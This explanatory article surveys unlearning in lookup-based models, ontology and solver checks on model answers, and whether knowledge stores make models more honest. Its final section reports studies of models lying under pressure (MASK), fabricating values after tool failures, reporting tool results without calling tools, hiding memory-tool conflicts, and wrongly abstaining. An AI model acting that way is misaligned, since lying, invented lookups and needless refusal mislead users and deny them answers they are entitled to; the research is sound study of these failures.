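Removing a fact from the weights is called *unlearning*, and researchers often test it with the TOFU benchmark, which contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. They train a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 200 of the questions (5%). A statistical test compares its answers to those questions with the answers of a model that was never trained on them. The benchmark also checks whether the model still answers other questions well.

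For LMLM and Co-LMLM, the researchers deleted the relevant entries. Neither model's answers then differed detectably from those of a model that had never seen the facts, and neither got worse at anything else the benchmark measured. The researchers compared deletion with negative preference optimization, a leading method that trains the model away from the unwanted answers. That method reduced general performance, and in the Co-LMLM experiment it also damaged the model's knowledge of authors it was supposed to remember.

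The developers of the lookup models ran both tests themselves, under ideal conditions for deletion. TOFU describes fictional authors whom no other document mentions, and the researchers made sure that the database covered all the facts. Real facts appear in many places. Co-LMLM's store has a separate entry for each marked fact in each document, so the largest version, with 2.2 billion entries, probably contains many copies of a famous person's date of birth. Someone who wants to delete it has to find every copy, along with other entries that reveal it, such as the person's age on a given day. Corrections, which neither team tested, have the same problem, because the model can still retrieve the other copies after an editor fixes one.

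Some knowledge also remains in the weights. With its store switched off, Co-LMLM still completed 33% of the T-REx statements correctly and answered 9% of the trivia questions. It may have guessed some of these from context, but it probably memorized others, because the software that marks facts misses a few. Deleting a fact from the store should still work better than deleting it from a database attached to an ordinary model, because the ordinary model may keep giving the old answer from memory.

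### Does understanding language require facts?

One objection to keeping all facts out of the weights is that the model would understand very little. To understand "She flew from Paris to Rome for the weekend", a reader needs to know that Paris and Rome are cities and roughly how far apart they are. LMLM's developers accept this, so they try to move only specific facts into the database. Experiments are needed to test whether they have chosen the right facts to move.

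Both teams tested their models on five sets of questions about common sense, everyday situations and elementary science. The largest LMLM averaged 37.8% and the standard model of the same size 37.7%, but random guessing would score 30.7%, so models this weak had little ability to lose. Co-LMLM provides better evidence because training on web pages raised its average to 55.1%, against 55.0% for the standard model. It scored about 2 points higher on one set of common-sense questions and about 2 points lower on elementary science. A version trained only on Wikipedia averaged about 1 point less than its standard counterpart.

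These tests are too easy to settle the question. The greater danger is that a model with too little knowledge in its weights may not search for a fact it needs. A doctor who reads that a patient takes two particular drugs may remember, without being asked, that they interact, but a model that keeps drug interactions in a database will miss this unless it runs a search. Co-LMLM failed to look up the needed fact in about a quarter of its PopQA errors, even though each question specified which fact was needed. Background knowledge also helps a model detect a bad result, such as the name of a club in place of a year.

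Larger models might handle both problems better, but neither team has trained one. The 2025 models trained on about 3 billion tokens, and Co-LMLM on about 90 billion. SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size and design as Co-LMLM, trained on 4 trillion. Co-LMLM with its largest store still had lower perplexity than SmolLM2 on unseen web pages, which is a good sign for the approach. However, both lookup models are base models, and turning one into an assistant would require further training, which could leave its vectors mismatched with its store.

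## Can formal rules catch a model's wrong answers?

Software can compare a query with the graph's ontology before anyone reads the answer, and reject the query if it breaks a rule. Advocates of symbolic systems consider this automatic checking one of the systems' main benefits. The rules catch nonsensical queries, such as one for a city's date of birth. But most wrong answers from recent models come from sensible queries that don't match the question, and rules of this kind rarely detect them. In an October 2026 study, a database's published rules flagged correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

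### Four rules and three questions about Dublin

Orzechowski and colleagues, who ran that study, explain the rules with a small invented ontology:

- A *domain* rule limits what can have a property. Anything with a date of birth is a person.
- A *range* rule limits the property's values. A birthplace is always a place.
- A *disjointness* rule states that two classes share no members. No person is a city.
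- A *declaration* rule requires every class and property in a query to appear in the ontology.

Suppose a model writes these three queries:

| Question | What the query asks for | Is the query right? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's date of birth | No | Flagged (error caught) |
| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | Yes | Flagged (false alarm) |
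| Who founded Dublin? | People born in Dublin | No | Passed (error missed) |

The first query treats a city as a person. The second is correct, but the ontology is missing a declaration for "population". The third breaks no rule, because people have birthplaces and Dublin is a place, but it returns people born in Dublin when the user asked who founded the city.

False alarms also arise because checkers apply the rules more strictly than formal logic does. In logic, a domain rule only lets a reasoner infer more facts. If the data gives a date of birth for someone recorded only as an author, the reasoner concludes that the author is also a person. Only a disjointness rule can make this a contradiction. A closed-world checker instead flags the author unless the ontology includes a rule that authors are people.

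### How often the rules were right

The study's main test used UniProt, the protein database. Seven models, two from Anthropic and five with open weights, each answered 210 software-generated questions three times, for 4,410 answers in all. They worked as agents that could run queries and read the results before answering. With no ontology in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 95.6% right, three of the open models got 81–82%, and the weakest model, Qwen3-Coder, got 1.6%.

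Orzechowski and colleagues compared rules from several sources. They took one set unchanged from the ontology that UniProt's maintainers publish. Software derived a second set from the data by allowing any pattern that occurs at least five times. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote further ontologies from a summary of the data, some with all names masked so that it couldn't recall the published one. For comparison, the researchers also flagged every query that returned nothing and had each agent's own model judge its answers.

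The software could check 3,383 of the answers. About 15.5% of those were wrong, so flagging answers at random would be right about that often.

| Source of the flags | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% |
| Rules derived from the data | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% |
| Model-written rules, names masked | 5.0% | 1.8% | about 34% |
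| Empty result | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81.3% |
| Model as judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31.3% |

The published ontology beat random flagging by 1.6 percentage points, which could be chance. The other rules gave fewer false alarms but missed more than nine in ten wrong answers.

Two annotators examined 32 of the published ontologies' false alarms from four graphs and agreed on the cause of 28. In 17 of these, the ontology had not declared a term that the data uses. The closed-world reading caused the other 11. Some published rules also contradict the data they describe. For example, UniProt's ontology declares one property to be a decimal number, but all 139 of its values are integers.

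Fixing such mismatches by hand can increase false alarms. For a private graph of nearly a billion triples, the published ontology used different names from the data, and checks against it flagged 56–73% of correct answers, depending on the model. After an expert spent three hours matching 115 terms, the false-alarm rate rose to 70–85%.

### Planted faults and real errors

The rates above are exploratory. The researchers had registered their main comparisons of the rules, before running any test question, for a different test in which they planted faults in correct queries. In that test, the published ontology flagged 8.6 percentage points more of the correct queries than the data-derived rules did, and 15.7 points more than the masked model-written rules did. Both differences exceeded the 5-point margin they had set in advance.

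The data-derived rules also caught 22 percentage points more of the faults that swapped in a class, property or constant of the wrong type. This comparison favored the data-derived rules because the researchers generated the swaps from the same data summary as those rules, so nearly every swap was a pattern the rules didn't allow.

The published ontology caught 60.1% of the planted faults, and the data-derived rules caught 75.6%. Retrying whenever a query returned nothing caught 79.2%, more than either, with no false alarms and no ontology. On real answers, however, the same method caught only 2.5% of errors.

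A planted fault, such as an invented identifier or a property of the wrong type, tends to match nothing in the data, and about 80% of queries with such faults returned no rows. An agent that runs its own queries sees the empty result and presumably tries something else before answering. The faulty queries left in its final answers mostly return plausible rows. Planted faults are therefore more like the errors an agent discards along the way than the ones in its final answers.

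Faults that changed only a query's meaning were much harder to catch. The researchers planted 245 of these, for instance by replacing a minimum with a maximum. The published, data-derived and masked model-written rules caught none. The lowest and highest values of a property have the same type, so a rule about types can't distinguish them. One model-written ontology without masking caught 25.7%, but it also flagged 29.4% of correct queries, so flagging queries at random at that rate would have caught slightly more of the faults.

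Real errors were similar. Annotators examined 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged and agreed on the type of error in 41. In 21 of those, the query had followed the wrong path through the graph, and in 13 it had the wrong filter or scope. Even a perfect ontology's rules would have caught almost none of these errors, because the queries were valid but didn't match the user's question, like the silently wrong SQL queries described earlier.

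### What happens when a model acts on a flag

A model judge can catch such errors because it reads the question along with the query, the results and the answer. Claude judges caught all 41 changes of meaning they were shown. On real answers, the agent's own model, used as a judge, caught twice as many errors as the published ontology did, with about the same rate of false alarms.

A flag is useful only if the response to it improves the answer. In the study, each flag gave the agent one more attempt:

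| Source of the flags | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Published ontology | 28 | 5 |
| Rules derived from the data | 3 | 1 |
| Empty result | 2 | 0 |
| Model as judge | 40 | 83 |

Acting on the judge's flags left the agents with 43 fewer correct answers. The published ontology wrongly flagged slightly more correct answers than the judge did, but the agents changed only 1% of these to wrong ones, compared with 18% for the judge. Perhaps a fluent argument about what the question meant is more likely to change a model's answer than a report of an undeclared term. The content of the ontology's reports seems to have mattered little, since a generic request to recheck the answer did about as well.

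### Two systems that report large gains

The best-known ontology checker, the Ontology-based Query Check, appears to have done much better. In *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, Allemang and Sequeda (2024) tested it with GPT-4 on the insurance questions that Sequeda and colleagues had used to compare graphs with SQL. In a typical mistake, GPT-4 wrote a query in which an agent "is sold by" a policy, although in the ontology a policy is sold by an agent. Six rules catch mistakes of this kind, and two more flag queries that return an internal identifier instead of something readable. Software describes each violation in an English sentence, and GPT-4 rewrites the query. After three failed repairs, the system reports the answer as unknown.

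With the check, 72.6% of answers were right, 8% were "unknown" and 19.4% were wrong. The paper compares the 72.6% with 42.9%, the share of queries that were right and passed the check at the first attempt. A fairer baseline is 54.2%, GPT-4's earlier score with the same prompt and no check. The gap between the two baselines suggests that the check rejected about a fifth of GPT-4's correct queries, though the figures come from separate runs and the paper doesn't report this rate.

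That estimate is close to what Orzechowski and colleagues measured when they ran the rules on UniProt. The six rules about the ontology flagged 34.8% of wrong answers and 22.1% of correct ones. All eight rules flagged 87.8% of wrong answers and 90.2% of correct ones, probably because the UniProt agents had to submit identifiers, which the last two rules treat as a mistake.

Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *KG-Guard*, replace the rules with a trained detector. It receives the part of the graph that a question-answering system retrieved, with marks on the entities in the question and on the proposed answers. A small neural network passes information along the graph's links and estimates whether each proposed answer is wrong. The F1 scores below measure how well each method identified the wrong answers of a system running on Llama 4 Scout:

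| Question set | Share of answers that were wrong | KG-Guard | GPT-5-mini as judge | Calling every answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestionsSP | 49% | 82.0 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 72% | 87.4 | 84.2 | 83.5 |
| PUGG (Polish) | 72% | 84.3 | 81.2 | 83.5 |

The last column shows how little an F1 of 84 means when most answers are wrong. KG-Guard clearly beats the trivial method only on WebQuestionsSP, where it caught about 81% of wrong answers. (Another measure, which ignores the cutoff for flagging an answer, shows a clear advantage on all three sets.)

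The researchers told the answering model which of its answers KG-Guard had flagged and asked it again, for up to five rounds. Exact match rose by about 17 points on every dataset, for example from 42.8% to 60.4% on WebQuestionsSP. They don't report how much it would have risen if they had asked the model again without using KG-Guard.

KG-Guard needs labeled examples of wrong answers, and the researchers trained a new detector for each system they tested. With a different question-answering system, GPT-5-mini detected wrong answers better than KG-Guard on all three sets. The labels come from the benchmarks' answer keys. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of questions from the two English sets and judged only about half to be sound, so KG-Guard may have learned some of the keys' mistakes.

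### Why checks help some systems and not others

Much of the disagreement comes from how often the model was wrong to begin with. If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong before the check, then

change in accuracy = *w* × (share of wrong answers fixed) − (1 − *w*) × (share of correct answers spoiled)

In the UniProt study, acting on the judge's flags fixed 7.6% of all wrong answers and spoiled 2.9% of all correct ones. With 15.5% of answers wrong, accuracy falls by 1.3 points. At the same rates, accuracy would stay the same if about 28% of answers were wrong, and would rise by about 2 points at 46%, GPT-4's error rate on the insurance questions. The share of wrong answers was higher still among those KG-Guard checked, at 49% to 72%. This is only a rough guide, because harder questions might change how often the flags fix or spoil answers.

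The UniProt study also includes a harder test, with 170 human-written questions about UniProt. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 11.8% on them and Qwen3.8 scored 9.0%. Scores were about the same on 101 questions about Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions. The researchers required an exact match, so some answers marked wrong may have been partly right. On the UniProt questions, the published ontology flagged 34.3% of Sonnet's wrong answers and 11.7% of its correct ones. About 95% of the answers it flagged were wrong, but random flagging would have been right nearly 90% of the time because Sonnet answered so few questions correctly. On the Rhea questions, flagging did no better than chance.

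The usefulness of a check also depends on what the model has already seen. GPT-4 wrote its insurance queries without seeing any results, so the check gave it the first sign of an error. The UniProt agents had already run their queries and could correct the obvious mistakes themselves. The ontologies differed too. The insurance ontology came with the benchmark and described its business concepts, while UniProt's doesn't declare everything its data uses.

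A developer should therefore measure how a check affects the final answers of the system that will use it, and compare that with the effect of a plain retry. The setup that Orzechowski and colleagues consider most likely in practice puts data-derived rules in the prompt and uses the published ontology as the check. In that setup, one retry raised average accuracy on UniProt by 1 point but lowered Qwen3.8's accuracy on a small corporate graph by 3.8 points.

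### Checking prose with a logic solver

Many answers, such as a chatbot's explanation of a refund policy, never pass through a database query. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks for such cases. A language model first translates the company's policy into logical rules, which experts can correct. Three models then translate each chatbot answer into premises and a conclusion, and a solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the rules. The service approves an answer only if the translations agree.

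*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives an example in which the solver clearly helps. A senior asks a chatbot whether $35.40 will cover admission to a park in the low season. The chatbot says no, because the price is $35.75 after the senior discount, a processing fee and tax. But using discounted credits sold by the park lowers the total to $35.34, even though it reduces the senior discount, so the correct answer is yes. The solver found this combination, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer correct.

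The service's overall results are less impressive than its advertising. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The paper by An and colleagues, who mostly work at AWS, reports 99.4% for a measure it calls soundness:

soundness = 1 − (faulty answers approved / all answers checked)

A checker that approves nothing has a soundness of 100%. The test contained 563 answers about policy documents, each checked three times:

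| Checker | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Faulty answers approved (of 558) | Soundness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| Three model judges, all agreeing | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 52.9% |
| One model judge with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 67.0% |
| Approving nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | 33.0% |

The service approved only 15% of the correct answers, and 5.6% of the answers it approved were faulty. The single judge approved nearly four times as many correct answers, and 7.3% of the answers it approved were faulty. An and colleagues argue that a wrong approval is far worse than a deferral in fields such as finance, where a person can review whatever the service doesn't approve. Their argument is reasonable if the company can afford to review most of its chatbot's answers.

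The translated policies in this test had no human corrections. In a test of only 62 decisions on an airline's refund policy, several hours of expert work raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced faulty approvals from two to none. The researchers also made most of the faulty answers mechanically, by deleting conditions or reversing claims. They acknowledge that real models may make different errors. In the UniProt study, planted faults were a poor guide to real errors.

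### The step from words to logic

A solver's proof applies only to the formula it receives, and a language model usually writes that formula. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the service might approve a student's claim that they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the formula omits the fact that the note is fake.

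A formal check can also fail because a model alters the text while passing it to the checking program. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes a system that tests whether a model's output follows its instructions. The system wrongly approved 23 outputs because GPT-4.1 had changed them into versions that did follow the instructions.

Software can easily confirm that a formula is well formed, but *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) calls checking its meaning an open challenge. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) give the example of a rule that all requests to a payment service must be "authenticated", which could mean that each request needs a particular security protocol or that any valid password or key will do. A system that enforces the looser version may admit requests that the rule's author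 meant to block.

Acar and Goldweber have a model propose several formulas for a sentence, and a solver orders them from strictest to loosest. The system starts from a strict formula and asks the model whether the extra situations allowed by the next formula would still satisfy the original sentence. It stops when the answer is no. In 20 cases that experts reviewed, this method never selected a formula that was too loose. Choosing the most common formula selected one that was too loose in 25% of cases, and so did asking the same model about each formula separately. Twenty cases is a small sample, and a check of 152 further statements found at least three unsafe choices.

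Even with a correct translation, a solver can confirm only that the conclusion follows from the premises. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) uses a solver to test whether the diagnoses in a model's radiology report follow from the findings in the same report. The check raised the precision of the remaining diagnoses but also removed some correct ones. If the model misread the scan, though, a wrong diagnosis can follow from the wrong findings and pass the check.

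A statement can follow from true premises and still mislead. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) give an example in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*. If tariffs for France will rise by 10%, it follows logically that tariffs will rise for "either France or some other European countries", so a solver would accept that claim. But most readers would take it to mean that other countries might face the increase, which the premise doesn't support. Chan and colleagues suggest having a language model list what readers are likely to infer from a claim, then checking each inference with logic. They have not tested this proposal.

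## Does an explicit store make a model more honest?

A knowledge base can correct many of a model's answers without making the model more honest, because the model can still misreport what it looks up. The best argument that a knowledge base improves honesty is that a failed lookup gives the model a clear reason to say "I don't know". Experiments only partly support this argument. No published experiment seems to measure the same model's honesty with and without a structured knowledge base.

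### How to tell a lie from a mistake

Many tests of truthfulness check only whether answers are correct, so a model that learns more facts looks more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally three times, with two additional indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, and it is inaccurate if the belief is false.

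The ten models in the paper's main ranking lied on 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2) of the examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The second correlation may exaggerate the decline in honesty, because an example counts as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief to contradict, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Still, knowing more facts didn't make these models honest. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their lying rates may not apply to current models.

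An explicit store, like greater knowledge, could make a model more accurate without making it more honest. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly when asked neutrally, and under pressure it contradicts its own neutral answer on 20. With a database, it might answer 95 correctly when asked neutrally, but it would be no more honest if it still contradicted itself on 20 under pressure.

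*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes one of MASK's six kinds of pressure, in which the model's private instructions contain the relevant facts and encourage it to tell the user something false. This situation is much like a database lookup. Ren and colleagues found that no kind of pressure accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies, so having the true fact in the prompt didn't protect against lying.

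Most people who query a database don't put this kind of pressure on the model. In ordinary use, the more relevant kinds of dishonesty are presenting a guess as a fact and claiming to have looked something up when it hasn't.

### The case for a gain

A similarity search nearly always returns something, because some passage is always the closest match. An exact query can return nothing, which is harder to mistake for evidence. Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, compared the two kinds of search on Wikipedia text. Both systems let a model search in several rounds. One ranked passages partly by similarity in meaning, while the other required exact terms, which the model could combine with AND, OR and NOT. The researchers then deleted the passages that supported the answers:

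| Response when the evidence is gone | Similarity search | Exact search |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 76.7% | 82.8% |
| Gave a wrong answer | 12.8% | 8.3% |

In the remaining cases, the model gave the right answer anyway. When the evidence was available and the two systems searched a very large Wikipedia collection, they were almost equally accurate, at 71.6% and 71.7%. Exact search therefore seems to improve abstention even where it doesn't improve accuracy. Both systems searched text, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of storing facts as triples or tables.

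Software can also record what the model looked up and what it guessed, as WikiSP did when it labeled GPT-3's guesses. In *PassiveQA* (2026), software works out why a question has no answer before the model writes its refusal, so the user can learn whether the knowledge base lacks the whole topic or only the detail. The method in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) shows the model's recalled facts next to the supplied ones, each with a confidence estimate that comes from training. These designs make the system more transparent to its user even if the model is no more honest, because their labels don't depend on the model's own account.

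A label helps only if its reader acts on it, and that reader is often another model. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for the color code of an invented item, letting it choose one of three codes or abstain. The model adopted a false code from a tool result in 14 of 24 trials. It did so in 15 of 24 when the result also included a label saying that nobody had checked it, two warnings and other metadata. With these additions, it accepted true codes in 3 of 12 trials, down from 11 of 12. The samples are small and the task is artificial, but the label didn't make the model more cautious about false codes in particular.

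### What an empty result can hide

*GenSPARQL* (2026) gives the example of searching a graph of the 2026 World Cup for the positions of Argentina's players. The query returns nothing because the graph doesn't record positions. Since the graph is incomplete, the honest report is "I couldn't find it" rather than "there is none". In other cases, the graph holds the answer and a better query would have found it, so even "I couldn't find it" is a mistaken abstention.

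*GenSPARQL* proposes having a language model generate missing values while the query runs. This makes the results more complete, but it puts a guess where a gap would have shown that the store lacked the value. Users will need a label to tell the generated values from the stored ones.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what a model tells the user after a lookup fails. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a fictional company system could supply, such as the balance of a particular account. The model had to call a tool, and the tool always returned something unusable. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or if it declined for a false reason, such as having no access to account balances. Each type of failure had 86 questions:

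| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| An error message (server error or timeout) | 0% |
| A result cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A result without the needed field | 14.0% |
| Outdated data | 18.6% |
| Garbled text in place of the value | 23.3% |
| The word "redacted" in place of the value | 45.3% |

So an empty result was a fairly good signal of ignorance, though an explicit error was better. "Dishonest" is a strong word for some of these responses. Repeating the garbled text as the answer also counted as a fabrication, for example. The judge compared each response with the tool's output and didn't measure what the model believed, so the test is closer to measuring faithfulness to that output than honesty.

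Sethi and colleagues reduced the overall rate of dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87% by telling the model to begin every answer with a line stating whether retrieval was OK or had FAILED. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined includes instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails. They also suggest having the software around the tool turn silent failures into explicit errors, but they haven't tested this. A database could easily do it by returning "no matching rows" as a warning instead of a success.

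### When the prompt holds too little information

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied what models do when the retrieved text doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. They called a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer, and used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort questions by this standard. When the context was insufficient, the leading models of 2024 often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, but they were also right 35–62% of the time, partly from memory. A rule that makes the model abstain whenever the context is insufficient would therefore discard many correct answers.

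A newer experiment comes closest to directly testing whether a store makes models admit ignorance. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) gave models the wiki for the game *Minecraft* as it stood on March 31, 2025. Of their 1,000 questions, 700 had answers in that wiki and 300 concerned later additions, such as copper horse armor. The researchers tested 27 models with no retrieval, with one search and with up to three searches. Many models ran both with and without intermediate reasoning, for a total of 40 setups.

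A model got credit on an unanswerable question only for stating that it lacked the information, not for denying that the item exists. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B answered that it "is not a recognized item in the game" and so gives 0 points. The correct figure is 4. The model made a closed-world assumption, treating an item missing from an incomplete source as nonexistent.

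One search made models significantly more likely to abstain in 38 of the 40 setups. Letting them search again made them significantly less likely to abstain in 30 of the 40. Average accuracy on the answerable questions only rose from 68.5% with one search to 69.3% with more. Adding better ranking and rewritten queries also reduced correct abstention in all 12 models tested. More related material apparently makes a question look answerable, even when the key fact is missing.

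Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention. This resembles the separation between accuracy and honesty in MASK. Abstention isn't the same as honesty, though, because a model that denies the armor exists may be mistaken rather than dishonest.

Models can also answer accurately from documents yet invent answers when the documents don't contain them. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% on questions that its documents answered, but invented answers to 30.4% of questions about things that didn't exist. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 17 of 35 models invented answers to more than a quarter of such questions, even with their best settings and fairly short documents.

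All of these experiments used text, and a structured source evidently doesn't guarantee cautious answers. Sawczyn and colleagues report that the model KG-Guard checked, which worked on a graph, could answer "unknown" but did so for only 6–23% of its entries on the three test sets, while 46–63% were wrong answers.

### When memory and the store disagree

A model can reject a true result because it contradicts memory, or accept a false result over a correct memory. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, measured both. They collected 542 factual questions and recorded each model's answer from memory. They then asked again with a tool result that they knew to be right or wrong. The ranges below cover four older models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the last column shows one run of the larger Llama 3.3 70B:

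| Memory | Tool result | What the model did | Small models | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Kept the right answer | 6.5–17.1% | 21% |
| Wrong | Right | Used the tool's answer | 86.0–93.1% | 96% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Repeated the tool's answer | 78.4–86.0% | 85% |

Trusting the tool is often sensible. Llama 3.1 8B answered only about 30% of the questions correctly from memory, so it should follow any tool that is right more often than that. The greater concern for honesty is that models did not disclose the disagreement between the tool's answer and their own. Annotators read 120 responses that repeated a wrong tool result and found that none mentioned a conflict.

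A model that repeats a database's wrong answer without mentioning a conflicting one is not necessarily lying, because reading the record may lead it to represent the contents as true. But in two of the four model families that Varlamov and colleagues probed, the right answer still ranked near the top of the model's internal representation when the model gave the tool's wrong answer. A more honest response would have mentioned both answers.

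The study also presented the same value as a passage of text instead of a tool result. With text, Qwen2.5 repeated wrong values 35 points less often and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 11 points less often, while the other three models showed no clear difference. Structured results can therefore make some models less likely to reject wrong values. However, Qwen2.5 also used correct values 25 points less often when they came as text, so part of its change was a general drop in using values from text, whether right or wrong.

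Claude Opus 5 showed no such preference when both formats were equally prominent. In Bronder's final experiment, the user announced two records in advance, one a tool result and the other plain text. The model adopted a false code from the tool result in 57 of 60 trials and from the text in all 60. Because the items were invented, the model had no memory of them that could conflict with the record. The experiment therefore measures trust in a source rather than the choice between two sources.

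Newer models seldom ignore a tool's result once they have it. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 tasks in which the tool's value contradicted what they had probably memorized. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to use the result in 4.4% of tasks and Grok-4.3 in 1.7%, compared with 30.4% for the older Llama 3.1 8B. But Soni counts following the tool as correct, while Varlamov and colleagues count it as an error if the model's memory was right. A model that always follows the tool would therefore do well on Soni's test and fail much of Varlamov's.

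In mathematics, however, *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) found that models followed their own reasoning over a tool's output in more than half of conflicts. Models are also less likely to follow supplied text about facts that change over time, according to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), even though such facts are a main reason to keep a database.

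A result can also be true but apply to another place or year. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with one-sentence statements about facts such as a state's minimum wage on a given date. On questions the models had answered correctly from memory, a false statement changed the answer to the wrong value in 75.4% of cases, and a true statement about the wrong place, date or entity did so in 29.3%. When asked separately, the models identified only 62.4% of these true statements as not applying to the question. When they did identify the mismatch, they still gave the misleading answer 20.3% of the time. Those errors look more like a failure to use what the model can detect than a lack of knowledge.

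A reliable store helps most when the model can use it to check information from another source. In a separate run, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a tool for verifying the code. The model used it in all 144 trials and never adopted a false code. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested an agent whose stored notes wrongly listed a user as an administrator. When the agent could consult an authoritative directory, it stopped granting access because of the false note. The tool and the directory were both correct by design, so neither experiment shows what happens when the second source is also wrong.

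### Lookups that never happened

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examined 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, the agents reported tool results without calling any tool in 0–42.5% of recorded runs.

The main cause was the software around the model. A model sometimes wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output. The software accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the call, so the user received a result the model had predicted instead of a real one. Stopping the model as soon as it finishes writing a call should prevent this. The agents were mostly models from 2025 or earlier, and other software would produce different rates.

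An agent that describes a plausible result without running a tool can fool people as well as automatic graders. Gurram compared human labels with those of a program that checked the tool calls and recomputed their results. Eight of the 18 disagreements involved such a run. The human graders had seen only a description of each task, not the correct values.

Models seem to skip the tool more often than they invent its output. In Soni's tests, the 19 models made no valid call on 12–29% of the tasks that needed one. When they did call the tool, they added invented data in at most 2.4% of tasks. An answer without a lookup isn't necessarily dishonest, but it is if the model knowingly presents a guess as a database record.

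Reliability depends on the model as well as the software. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), Qwen3-32B made an unsupported claim in 33 of 512 responses, even though it had a tool that would have settled each question and instructions not to guess. Gemma 4 called the tool every time and made no unsupported claims. In a separate experiment with 64 cases, a rule that forced a check whenever evidence was missing corrected all ten wrong claims without spoiling any correct answers.

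### Training a model to admit ignorance

The most obvious alternative to a store is a model that declines to answer when it doesn't know. Without a store, the leading models described earlier guess on 4% to 59% of the questions they can't answer correctly. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, exact search reduced wrong answers by less than 5 percentage points. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, and the models differ in more than their training for abstention. But the range is so wide that the choice of model probably affects abstention more than the choice of store does.

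Training can improve one behavior while making others worse. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 3 to abstain when the context was insufficient. It abstained more often but gave fewer correct answers. Varlamov and colleagues trained four models to keep a correct memory when the tool was wrong. Two improved without becoming less willing to use correct results. With one training method, Mistral kept its correct answers 42 percentage points more often, but it used correct tool results 28 points less often and abstained after tool errors 58 points less often. They tried 20 combinations of model and method, including prompts, and 19 reduced abstention after errors or on unanswerable questions.

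Too much caution is also a fault. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly abstained on 25.9% of questions and GPT-5 on 6.5%.

Intermediate reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. It made 8 of the 13 models in *DeclineCraft* significantly less likely to admit ignorance without retrieval, and none more likely. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem has a solution, but often fail to report that a problem is unsolvable. If that holds for factual questions, training a model to report what it already represents would improve honesty more directly than giving it another source.

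Ren and colleagues tried two such interventions on Llama 2 models. Instructing the models to be honest raised their honesty scores by 9 to 12 points, and adjusting their internal representations raised the scores by 7 to 13 points. The models still lied often under both interventions, and they are now very old.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would run the same current model in at least three setups: without a store, with the facts in ordinary text, and with the same facts in a database. The model should get the same number of tool calls in both setups that have a store. Otherwise, a difference between them could come from extra rounds of work or better coverage.

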